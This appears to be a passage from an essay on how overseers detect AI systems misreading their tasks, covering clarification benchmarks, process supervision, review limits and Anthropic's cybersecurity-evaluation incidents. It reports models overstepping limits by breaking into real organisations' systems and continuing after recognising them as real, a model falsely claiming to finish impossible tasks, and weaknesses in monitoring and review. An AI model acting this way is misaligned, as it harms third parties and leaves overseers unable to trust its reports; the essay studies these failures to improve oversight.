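One distinguishing case can replace all of these checks if she judges it correctly. If she misjudges it, she confirms the wrong reading and will probably trust the program more. A chosen case also tests only the readings somebody thought of, whereas random checks can reveal a misreading that nobody suspected.

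Finding a distinguishing case requires knowing both readings of the task. The manager doesn't know the system's reading, and the system, though it can run the program it wrote, may never have considered hers. She can guess at likely misreadings, as experienced programmers do when they test for empty lists and repeated entries, but with an unfamiliar task she may not know which misreadings are likely. Even if she has two candidate programs, finding an input on which they differ can take a long search, while judging that input may take seconds. A distinguishing case is like a certificate in NP, which can be hard to find but is quick to check, so a weaker overseer has reason to let the system do the searching.

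### Letting the system search for the case

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried this with a tool called TiCoder. A language model writes many candidate programs and many possible tests for one request. The tool runs every test on every program and shows the user the test that best divides the programs. She decides whether the program she wants should pass that test, and the tool discards the programs that conflict with her answer. It can then repeat the process.

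One request in their paper is for a function that recognises lowercase letters joined with an underscore. Its author wanted exactly two groups of letters, as in `aa_bb`, but some of the programs also accept `aa_bb_cc`. A test on `aa_bb` would teach the tool nothing, because these programs all accept it. A test on `aa_bb_cc` separates them. If *G*⁺ is the set of remaining programs that pass a test and *G*⁻ the set that fail it, the test's score is

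$$s = \frac{\min(|G^+|, |G^-|)}{\max(|G^+|, |G^-|)}.$$

An even split scores 1, a split of 90 to 10 scores 0.11, and a test on which all the programs agree scores 0. If there were always a test that split the remaining programs evenly, seven answers would be enough to reduce a hundred programs to one.

In a study of TiCoder, fifteen programmers from industry and academia reviewed GPT-3.5's code suggestions for three small tasks. At most one suggestion per task was correct, and the participants had to pick it out or say that none was. Each participant did one task with a plain list of five suggestions, one with a version of TiCoder that asked whether a test should pass, and one with a version that asked them to supply the test's output. They were right 40% of the time with the plain list, 84% when they accepted or rejected tests, and 64% when they supplied outputs. Only the difference between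 40% and 84% was statistically significant. The researchers had chosen tests that would eliminate one or two of the buggy suggestions, so the study measures how much such a test helps once somebody has found one.

The study by Fakhoury and colleagues also shows how an overseer can misjudge such a case. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. A mistake like this makes the tool discard every correct program. They say participants might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it.

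A larger test of the tool replaced the user with each problem's reference solution. Because the reference solution never makes a mistake, the results are an upper limit on what real users could achieve. On 427 short Python problems, GPT-4-32k's first program was right 67.1% of the time. One yes-or-no answer raised this to 81.6%, and five raised it to 83.7%. For 12.7% of the problems, none of the model's hundred programs was right, so no answer from the user could have selected a correct one.

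The proposed tests are guesses about what the user wants. In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), which introduced TiCoder, the first test TiCoder showed matched the intended behaviour for only 61% of the problems in the same collection. That doesn't matter much, since rejecting a test also eliminates programs. A more serious limit is that the score depends on disagreement among the candidates. If all hundred programs keep repeated names, a test with repeated names scores 0, which gives no reason to show it. The tool therefore helps the manager least when every candidate shares the same misreading.

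### Keeping several readings open

TiCoder looks for ambiguity in an instruction, but examples can be ambiguous too. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls the problem of detecting this "inductive ambiguity identification" and illustrates it with a well-known parable. The US army trains a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learns to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A better system would notice that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about them. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* suggests that this exchange could use either a description of the possible categories in words or new pictures that tell them apart.

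"Knows what it knows" learning, or KWIK, is a way to decide when to ask. Its inputs are a set of hypotheses about what the person wants and a stream of cases. For each case, its output is either an answer or the symbol ⊥, which means "I don't know". In the simplest version, where each hypothesis gives a definite answer, it works like this:

1. Work out what each remaining hypothesis implies for the new case.
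2. If they all agree, give that answer.
3. If they disagree, output ⊥ and ask the person for the right answer.
4. Discard every hypothesis that conflicts with what the person said.

Each question removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with twenty asks at most nineteen questions. If one of the twenty is correct and the person answers correctly, the learner never gives a wrong answer, because it answers only when all its remaining hypotheses agree, and the correct one is always among them. This holds even if later cases look nothing like earlier ones. A learner whose hypotheses included both "tank type" and "brightness" would output ⊥ on its first sunny photograph of an American tank.

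The guarantee fails if the learner's set of hypotheses doesn't contain the right one. A learner that considered only brightness would classify the sunny American tank as Soviet without asking anyone. A larger set is more likely to contain the right hypothesis, but the learner then also has to ask about many distinctions nobody cares about. As of 2016, according to Taylor and colleagues, efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite ones. One extension works in some cases where no hypothesis in the set is right, but the number of answers it needs from the person can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

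*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) applies similar caution to a reward that a person has written by hand. The method takes three inputs: the reward the designer wrote (the proxy), the environment she had in mind when she wrote it, and a set of rewards she might really have wanted. Its output is a probability for each reward in that set. It treats the proxy as evidence about what she wanted, on the assumption that designers tend to pick proxies that work well in the environment they have in mind. In symbols, the probability that a designer who wants *r\** writes the proxy *r̃* is

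$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, U(r^*, \tilde r)\big),$$

where *U* is how well a system that maximises *r̃* does by the standard of *r\** in that environment, and *β* measures how carefully the designer chose. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each *r\** once we have seen *r̃*.

Suppose the delivery company that scores routes by distance could instead have scored them by mean wait, and that we start out thinking it equally likely to want short distances or short waits. Suppose also that it chose the distance score while testing on a day with ten customers in the west and one in the east. Both scores would have sent the van west that day, so a company that wanted short waits was as likely to pick the distance score as one that wanted short distances. Its choice is therefore no evidence of which it wanted, and the odds remain even.

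Now suppose the company tested on a day with the ten customers in the east. The distance score gives a mean wait of 9.4 minutes, and the other score gives 4.6. If *β* = 1 and a minute counts as much as a kilometre, a company that wanted short waits would pick the distance score only 0.9% of the time, and one that wanted short distances would pick it 73% of the time. Choosing the distance score therefore raises the probability that the company wants short distances to about 99%. A written goal is evidence of intent only to the extent that another goal would have produced worse results in the cases its author considered.

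A planner with these probabilities can avoid actions for which the candidate rewards differ sharply, or refer them to the overseer. As with KWIK, the intended reward has to be among the candidates. The assumption about designers, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also makes, fails when a company uses distance only because it already records it.

### Do current agents notice and ask?

Language models don't come with an explicit list of the possible readings of a task, so experiments are needed to find out whether they notice an ambiguity. Trinh and colleagues gave models a tool for asking clarifying questions, and two other benchmarks from 2026 record how often agents ask during ordinary work.

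For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete. In the other six, the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (such as which data the agent may not open) were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools). Each row of the table averages 2,880 runs.

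| Instructions | Completed the task | Respected the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An overseer would probably notice a problem when the goal was missing, since the agents seldom finished. When only the constraints were missing, they finished as often as with complete instructions, and someone who looked only at the finished work would see nothing wrong. The zero in the last row is harsh, because Huang and colleagues judged the agents by rules that nobody had told them. Still, the agents could have asked before opening a credentials file, and they rarely asked when constraints were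 unclear.

Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked for information or permission in an average of 26.6% of runs in one harness and 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Nobody replied to these requests. To estimate how much replies would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a request with the average result for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. This assumes that a reply would supply everything the agent lacked.

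Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied maintenance work on software systems, such as deleting old branches of a code repository. They wrote 32 instructions for each of 69 kinds of task, varying how clearly each stated the intended action, how precisely it named the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The correct action was always the same. Across five combinations of model and harness, agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. When they acted, they changed the wrong object or went beyond the intended scope 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, or in 27% to 46% of all runs.

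Vague targets hurt performance the most. When the instructions fit several objects instead of naming one, the share of actions that were correct and went no further than necessary fell from 67.9% to 8.6%, but the agents still acted in 59.5% of runs, down from 70.9%. How much damage an action could do made almost no difference to whether the agents acted.

Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but not steadily more often as the intended action became vaguer. Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness asked in 63.1% of runs at the second-vaguest level and 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent that sees several candidate branches has an obvious question to ask, while an agent with a vague purpose has nothing specific to ask about. If so, agents ask less reliably about the purpose of the work than about details whose alternatives they can see. The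 study used mostly small models with confirmations switched off, so more capable models in a more cautious setting may ask more often.

Telling a model to ask clarifying questions doesn't solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask either did so on every query, which is tiresome for users, or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. They instead train models with two rewards. The first is larger the more the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer. The second depends on whether the query was actually ambiguous. To use these rewards, someone must already have supplied the correct answers and marked the ambiguous queries, and a weaker overseer may lack the knowledge to do this.

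### Do abler systems misunderstand less?

An older dispute about superintelligence concerns whether the problem will disappear as systems improve, because a more intelligent system should be better at working out what people mean. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warned that a machine programmed to maximise human happiness might do something its programmers would hate, such as putting everyone on a dopamine drip.

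In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) calls this scenario incoherent because it requires a machine that is intelligent enough to be unstoppable but also thinks benevolence could mean forcing people onto a dopamine drip. Such a machine would know that its reasoning can fail, because its concepts have fuzzy edges and it has to cut its searches short. Its programmers' protests would be strong evidence that its reasoning had failed. Loosemore argues that it could dismiss that evidence only if its designers had built in what he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".

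The usual answer is that the machine understands what its programmers intended but doesn't care. According to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply to Loosemore, Yudkowsky expects the machine to understand the protest and realise that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake. It carries on because nobody programmed it to want what its programmers want. On this view, the machine's intelligence improves its beliefs and plans, but its goal comes from code that people wrote before it was intelligent, and understanding their intention doesn't change that code.

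Loosemore proposes a part of the program that compares the machine's goals with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky also thinks this is a good idea, but he points out that programmers can get the checking code wrong too. If that code told the machine to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code, the machine might do this best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, since a machine that must consult its programmers before acting would have to consult them before touching their brains. His point is strong if the check blocks any action the programmers haven't approved, although the block must itself work as intended. But if the machine treats their approval as one more quantity to maximise, Yudkowsky's worry still applies.

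Today's language models often follow ordinary-language instructions as the user meant them, even though nobody has written a definition of happiness in code. Critics of the genie argument count this as evidence against it, because these systems both predict what people mean and act on it. Others answer that the argument was about machines that maximise a hand-written goal, so it has little bearing on language models.

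The dispute affects which question an overseer should ask. A machine that can identify what she wants but isn't guided by it hasn't, strictly speaking, misunderstood its task. It could correctly answer which of two routes she would prefer, and then take the other. She learns more by having it commit to what it will do in a case where the two tasks require different actions, and then checking that it does so.

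The evidence on whether more capable models misunderstand their tasks less often is mixed. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions, but came fourth and fifth of the five models when something was ambiguous or missing. Giving the models credit for the questions they asked did not change this order. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the result shows that a model can outperform others when its instructions are complete and still do worse than them when the instructions have gaps.

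Even an able system can't know a fact it can't work out from the information it has, though it may guess correctly more often. Better guesses mean fewer errors, but the remaining ones are harder for the overseer to find. If a better model's interpretation agrees with the overseer's in 99.9% of cases instead of 95%, she needs 2,995 random checks instead of 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one disagreement.

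### Hiring experts and dividing the work

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that hiring experts is a poor solution for someone who can't judge them. If he is right, the fact that people already depend on experts more capable than themselves is weak evidence that an overseer could rely on AI systems in the same way. A client who knows nothing about structural engineering can't easily tell a good engineer from a confident one, and may not know which requirements to mention. More money buys more candidates, but she still has to choose among them. Clients do rely on licences and track records, but these are only as good as the judgement of whoever examined the candidates or assessed their earlier buildings.

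Asking about a case where the readings give different results helps with part of this difficulty. The shop manager can't judge the code, but she can easily say whether Ana should get one letter or two. This works when the client understands the difference between the results. If an engineer asks whether the design should allow for a flood and a storm at once, the client may have no opinion worth acting on, even though the safety of her house depends on the answer.

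But giving each expert a smaller job can lose the intent of the whole task, as Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, has pointed out. Suppose the manager's project goes to three helpers: one finds the shared names, one prints address labels and one posts the letters. The first helper receives only the request for shared elements. If he had known that each name would become a letter, he might have guessed that the manager wanted no repeats. Instead, he returns Ana's name twice, the second helper prints a label for every name, and the third posts a letter for every label. Ana gets two letters, although every helper followed the instructions.

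The manager could pass the whole purpose along with every piece of the task, but then each helper has more to read and understand. This isn't possible in some versions of Christiano's scheme, which limit an overseer's input to a few dozen words. If the helpers don't get the whole purpose, somebody has to compare the assembled result with it, and the overseer may have divided the task to avoid making that judgement.

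## What do feedback and signs of progress reveal while the work goes on?

If the shop manager waits for the finished result before checking it against her purpose, Ana's second letter may already be in the post. The manager would rather learn of the mistake earlier, from a progress signal. A progress signal is evidence, available before the work is finished, of whether the work is approaching its goal. It might be a falling count of errors, a customer's phone call or a line in a log.

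People mostly use progress signals to see whether a system is getting anywhere. Detecting a misunderstanding with them is harder, because a system working on the wrong task also makes real progress on that task. To help detect a misunderstanding, a signal should track the intended task, come early, take little effort to read and not depend on the system's own account of its work.

It is hard to get all of these at once. Customer complaints track waiting times closely, but they arrive after people have waited. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about business strategies. Whether a strategy made money is a clear measure of success, but finding out can take years, and there are few such results to learn from. Earlier signals usually have to be forecasts, such as an estimated arrival time, and a forecast is only as good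 as the assumptions behind it. Signals that are quick to check may also measure the wrong thing. A dispatcher who receives 500 routes a morning can glance at one number for each, but that number is more likely to be something the company already records than something she cares about.

Independence matters because a system measures its progress against its own idea of the task. Its reports may also be false. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5, given impossible coding tasks, falsely claimed to have completed them in 29% of samples. An overseer can expose such a claim by running the code. But if the routing system takes "best" to mean the fewest kilometres and reports that it has nearly reached the best possible route, the report is true and will pass any check of its accuracy.

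### Shorter routes, longer waits

Suppose a twelfth customer, 1 km west of the depot, joins the one 3 km west and the ten 4 km east. The routing system tries one order of stops after another and keeps each route that is shorter than the last.

| Draft | Order of stops | Distance | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Far west, east, near west | 15 km | 9.8 min |
| 2 | Near west, east, far west | 13 km | 6.2 min |
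| 3 | East, near west, far west | 11 km | 5.0 min |
| 4 | Near west, far west, east | 10 km | 8.7 min |

The distance falls with every draft, while the mean wait falls for three drafts and then rises by 3.7 minutes. A dispatcher who compared the two columns after the third draft would have had good reason to use distance as a proxy for waiting time. The two fall together at first because a van that drives past a customer's door and comes back later wastes both distance and time. Once the system has removed that waste, it can save the last kilometre only by making the ten customers in the east wait longer. So an overseer who has tested a proxy only on early, clumsy work hasn't tested it on the more refined work where it is most likely to fail.

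In the fourth draft, the system's own measure improves while an independent measure of the intended task stalls or gets worse. This is the strongest pattern an overseer can hope for. If both measures had stalled, the system might have lacked the skill to do better. Steady improvement by its own measure makes that explanation unlikely, and a misunderstanding or a misspecification more likely.

The pattern still doesn't prove that the AI has misunderstood its task. No order of stops gives a mean wait below five minutes, so progress could have stalled after the third draft because that draft was already close to the limit. Results can also get worse for a while during good work, as when a programmer breaks half the tests while rebuilding a module properly. The overseer needs to know roughly how much improvement is still possible, or she has to wait and see whether the gap persists.

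She will see no gap if she reads the same proxy that the system uses. Suppose her screen shows kilometres because the vans already record them. She and the system then rely on the same falling number, so their agreement is no evidence about waits. Adding fuel use and drivers' hours doesn't help much, because both fall with distance. Ten independent signs that each double the odds that the system is on the right task would together multiply those odds by 1,024. Ten signs that all derive from distance would do little more than double them. A good test of a new gauge is whether it would read differently if the system were minimising distance instead of waits.

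*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the same problem in safety research. Ten papers may each offer evidence that a new model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, they can be wrong together, and someone who counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

### Marking answers and marking steps

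The overseer's own judgements are signals too. She can judge the final result (outcome feedback) or the steps that led to it (process feedback). A pupil who reduces 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A teacher who marks the working will spot the mistake straight away, but one who marks only answers will give full marks and find out only when the pupil crosses out the threes in 13/39 and gets 1/9.

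In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato and co-authors (2022) at DeepMind measured this difference by training language models on school-level math problems. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps, and needed less human labelling. But they found that getting the steps right required either feedback on steps or a scoring model that imitated it. In their best system, which used a learned scoring model, 3.4% of the solutions with a correct answer contained faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

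In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and co-authors at OpenAI (2023) used harder, competition-style problems and collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. They trained one scoring model on these judgements and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of 1,860 attempted solutions to every test problem. The model trained on steps picked a solution with the correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers.

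Later results were less encouraging. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. The step-scoring models of the time typically failed to generalize to problems harder than those they were trained on. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, a reasoning model whose training relied heavily on whether final answers were correct, lists step scoring among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was right. They also concluded that a system trained against a step-scoring model would learn to exploit it.

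In all of this work, the model and the people judging its steps had the same task in mind, which was to solve the stated problem. The results are therefore better evidence about whether feedback exposes bad reasoning than about whether it exposes a misunderstanding. If a driver heading west makes every turn correctly, someone checking the turns against the planned route will approve them all, but someone checking whether they shorten the waits will object at the first junction. A dispatcher who judged the route by mean wait would also catch the error from outcome feedback, but only once the route was complete. Process feedback can come earlier, but it reveals a wrong task only if the person giving it compares the steps with the task's purpose.

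### Approving steps without the context

Some researchers have proposed using process feedback to keep powerful AI safe. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes examines a version he attributes to Holden Karnofsky, in which an AI carries out a project as follows.

1. The AI thinks about what to do next, without access to the internet or to people.
2. It prints out a proposed step, such as an email to send.
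3. From time to time a person audits a proposal by judging how good it looks, without trying it out. The AI's training uses that judgement.
4. The project goes on, but the training never uses the consequences of a step in the real world.

Byrnes agrees that this removes one danger. Because the training never rewards the AI for the results of its actions, it doesn't reinforce habits like acquiring money or influence. But he thinks the scheme reveals less about the AI's work than its name suggests. A printout shows only the proposed step, which may follow five hours of hidden thinking. The scheme's supporters hope that nothing else important happened in that time, but Byrnes objects that they have no plan to ensure this.

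The auditor may also know too little about the project to judge the step. In Byrnes's example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This could be an excellent question or a waste of time, and an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell which. The AI aims only to do well in the audit, so the project's progress depends entirely on her judgement. She would have to be able to pick out the one useful proposal from a thousand or a million similar ones, not just recognise a good proposal once she has studied it. Byrnes suspects that an audit good enough for this would amount to redoing much of the project.

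Some steps are right for reasons the auditor could not follow even with the full context. Byrnes mentions move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. Expert players commenting on the program's style said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing the same moves.

An overseer who approves only steps she can follow will catch some misunderstandings, because a step that serves the wrong task will often look pointless to her. She will also reject good steps whose point she can't see, and she can't tell these false alarms from correct detections. Byrnes expects this restriction to greatly reduce the performance of future systems, though he allows that it may not hurt current ones and may even help them. He thinks careful audits with AI assistance would reduce the loss but not eliminate it.

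Byrnes also thinks step-by-step approval leaves goal misgeneralisation unsolved, where a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. An AI could come to care about the long-run course of a project because this helps it predict what auditors will like. As long as that goal and the audits agree, feedback on each step strengthens the goal instead of exposing it. Byrnes bases much of this on his expectation that future AI will learn roughly as human brains do, and he says readers who expect something else may reach a different conclusion.

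### Which tasks give good signals?

Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, people measure success by a clear quantity, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text. In "normal science", they also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret it and what to try next. These judgements are less exact, but new experiments and mathematical proof keep correcting them. Carlsmith considers humanity's record here fairly strong, though weaker where experiments are hard. Neuroscientists have limited access to living brains, for example, and economists often can't run controlled trials.

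Carlsmith's third category is conceptual research, where people can only think and argue about the work and never get to see the answer afterwards. His examples include philosophy, futurism and some political debates. He would therefore trust AI systems first with the empirical part of safety research, which resembles normal science, and he hopes this can then provide better ways to judge the conceptual part. When output is hard to evaluate, he suggests also relying on evidence about what produced it, such as how an AI behaves in areas where people can check its work.

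*Automated alignment is harder than you think* divides tasks slightly differently. A crisp task has clear criteria, so experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria but may still be easy to judge. For example, almost anyone can check whether an image contains a bus, though few people could write down exact criteria for it. The difficult tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what test results imply about how a model will behave after release. Asking more people is of limited use, because errors in the same direction don't average out.

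Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They abandoned the idea after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists could correct this long-standing mistake because they could test the idea and survive being wrong. The paper argues that alignment research lacks this safety, since people might learn that an assessment was too optimistic only after releasing a dangerous model. It supports this claim with arguments and examples, but no new experiments.

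These rankings concern how well an overseer can judge the quality of the work. For detecting a misunderstanding, normal science ranks above work measured by a single number. A single number is the clearest signal of skill, but if it is the wrong number, the overseer and the system rely on the same faulty proxy, as the dispatcher and her system did with kilometres. An experiment in normal science is a more independent signal because it can produce a surprising result in something nobody was trying to improve. Conceptual work still ranks last. If the dispatcher asks for a policy on which customers deserve priority, and the system takes "deserve" to mean "pay the most", she may notice this when she reads the policy, but no later measurement will reveal it.

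### Reviewing an agent every ten steps

With agents that work through hundreds of steps, the overseer also has to consider how long an error lasts before she finds it. Suppose she reviews the work every 10 steps, and each review catches an existing error 30% of the time. On average an error begins halfway between two reviews, so 5 steps pass before the first review that could catch it. An average of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, reviews then miss it before one succeeds, and every miss adds another 10 steps. In a task that never ends, the expected delay is

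$$5 + 10 \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 28 \text{ steps}.$$

Reviewing twice as often would halve the delay to about 14 steps. Doubling the catch rate to 60% would reduce it to about 12. Even a reviewer who never missed an error would take 5 steps on average to find one. Real tasks end, sometimes before a review has caught the error. In a 50-step task, an error that is equally likely to begin at any step gets past every review about 39% of the time.

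The calculation assumes that each review has an independent 30% chance of catching the error, which is doubtful for misunderstandings. If the overseer missed the error at step 20 because the work looked sensible to her, it will probably look sensible at step 30 as well. In the extreme case, her first review catches 30% of misunderstandings and the other 70% last until the task ends, however often she reviews. To catch those, she would need a different reviewer or a different signal. More reviews also mean more false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a hundred reviews of faultless work would stop the agent five times on average.

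Overseers also have to choose how much work to review at a time. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested the effect of this choice using pairs of plans for software agents. One plan in each pair contained one action that the software would accept but the goal didn't call for, such as exchanging an item for a version the customer hadn't requested. The other plan had the right action in its place. Six language models judged the plans before the agent carried them out, reading between one and eight actions at a time. The table gives results for two of these models on online shopping tasks.

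| Actions per review | Llama-3.3-70B: bad plans caught | Llama-3.3-70B: good plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: bad plans caught | Claude Opus 4.8: good plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 100% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 100% | 32.3% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 100% | 74.2% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |

Each of the six judge models told good plans from bad ones best when it read one or two actions at a time. The longest reviews had the highest catch rates, but largely because the models rejected more plans of every kind. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected every plan when it read eight actions at a time.

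Much of the trouble came from missing information. A judge reading eight planned actions has to assess the later ones without seeing the results of the earlier ones. When Han and colleagues supplied those results, the gap between the Llama model's two rates for eight actions rose from 3.5 to 49 percentage points. So an overseer gains from letting harmless steps, such as looking up an order, run first and using their results to judge the next step.

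Because every review has a fixed overhead, which Han and colleagues estimate, reviewing actions one at a time takes about 3.6 times as much reading per action as reviewing them in groups of eight. Each bad plan in the experiment contained an error that was visible in a single action, so the results don't show how well short reviews would detect a misunderstanding that becomes apparent only over many steps, each of which looks reasonable.

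### More work than anyone can review

People who approve an agent's actions all day are unlikely to keep catching errors at a steady rate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also cite research on experienced software developers, who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code which passed its tests was correct. Neither shortcut is a good way to find a misunderstanding, because the plan is the agent's own account and the tests may rest on the same reading of the task as the code.

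Mitchell and colleagues connect this with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983. The more an automated system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues' work is a position paper that reviews earlier studies and doesn't measure how much the catch rate of people overseeing agents declines. An agent that asked for help at the right moments could spare its overseer much of this watching, but in the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, agents asked in only about a tenth to a quarter of runs with incomplete instructions.

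Even an alert reviewer has only so many hours. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the limit as

$$V \times L \le C,$$

where *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, *L* is the time a proper review of one output takes, and *C* is the time reviewers have. The dispatcher with 500 routes a morning is already over the limit. When the work exceeds the limit, reviewers have to skip some outputs or look at each one less carefully.

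More accurate systems don't necessarily solve this. In Naito's example, an agency receives three times as many applications once developers use AI, but improves its screening and makes errors half as often. The number of harmful approvals is then 3 × ½ = 1.5 times what it was. Rarer errors may also be harder to find, since human inspectors miss a larger share of the things they seldom see.

The agency might not notice the change, because it can count only the errors it finds. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 outputs with 100 errors, find 80 of them and miss 20. A year later they receive 3,000 outputs with 150 errors. With a third as much time for each output, they find only 40% of the errors, so they find 60 and miss 90. The number found has fallen by a quarter, which looks like an improvement in the work, but the number missed has more than quadrupled.

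Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. If the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years. Naito's argument is theoretical, and he hasn't calibrated the limit with data, though he cites evidence from patent offices. Examiners with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. His analysis applies to institutions that can't control how much people submit. A company that finds it can't review its agents' work can also give them less to do.

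### An error from January that surfaced in August

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes a mistake that went unnoticed for months. Several Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and it set no limits on where they could look. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the internet connection open. When the models came across real organisations' systems, they mistook them for part of the exercise and gained unauthorised access.

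The models took their task to be finding the flag on any system they could reach, but the intended task covered only the simulated targets. The specification caused much of this misunderstanding because it contained a false statement and left out the boundary. Anthropic thinks the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly specified which systems were in scope. But the prompt doesn't fully explain their behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system and continued anyway, reasoning in two of them that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

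Neither company noticed while the exercises were running. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, and two days later Anthropic began searching its records for anything similar. It looked at 141,006 runs and identified three incidents within a day, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had contacted by then hadn't detected anything either. Anthropic said that monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner.

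According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, the company wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The runs included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

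That model had given a rather clear sign of trouble. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model accidentally made its exercise impossible and then tried eight times to abandon it. It had no way to exit, so it looked for other ways to finish. Software can easily count repeated attempts to quit, whether or not the model describes its situation correctly.

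Asking the model about its situation would have been less straightforward. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it answered 79% of the time that the system had been built for the exercise, and 21% of the time that the system was real but still part of the exercise. It never answered that the system probably belonged to an unrelated third party. An overseer who knew which machines the exercise contained could have spotted the mistake in either answer, but one who didn't would have had no reason to doubt them. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted it had at first accepted Claude's statements about what Claude believed without other evidence.

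Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Claude may share blind spots with the Claude models it reviews, and METR has agreed to carry out its own investigation. The first scan does not have this weakness. The exercises were supposed to have no internet connection, so a connection to a public address was evidence of a fault whatever the model believed. A program could have checked for such connections while the January run was still going on.

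## Can a trained system learn the wrong task and still pass every test?

The models in Anthropic's security exercises had a written prompt, so people could reread it and find the false statement. An overseer may have no such text when a system has learned its task from examples or rewards.

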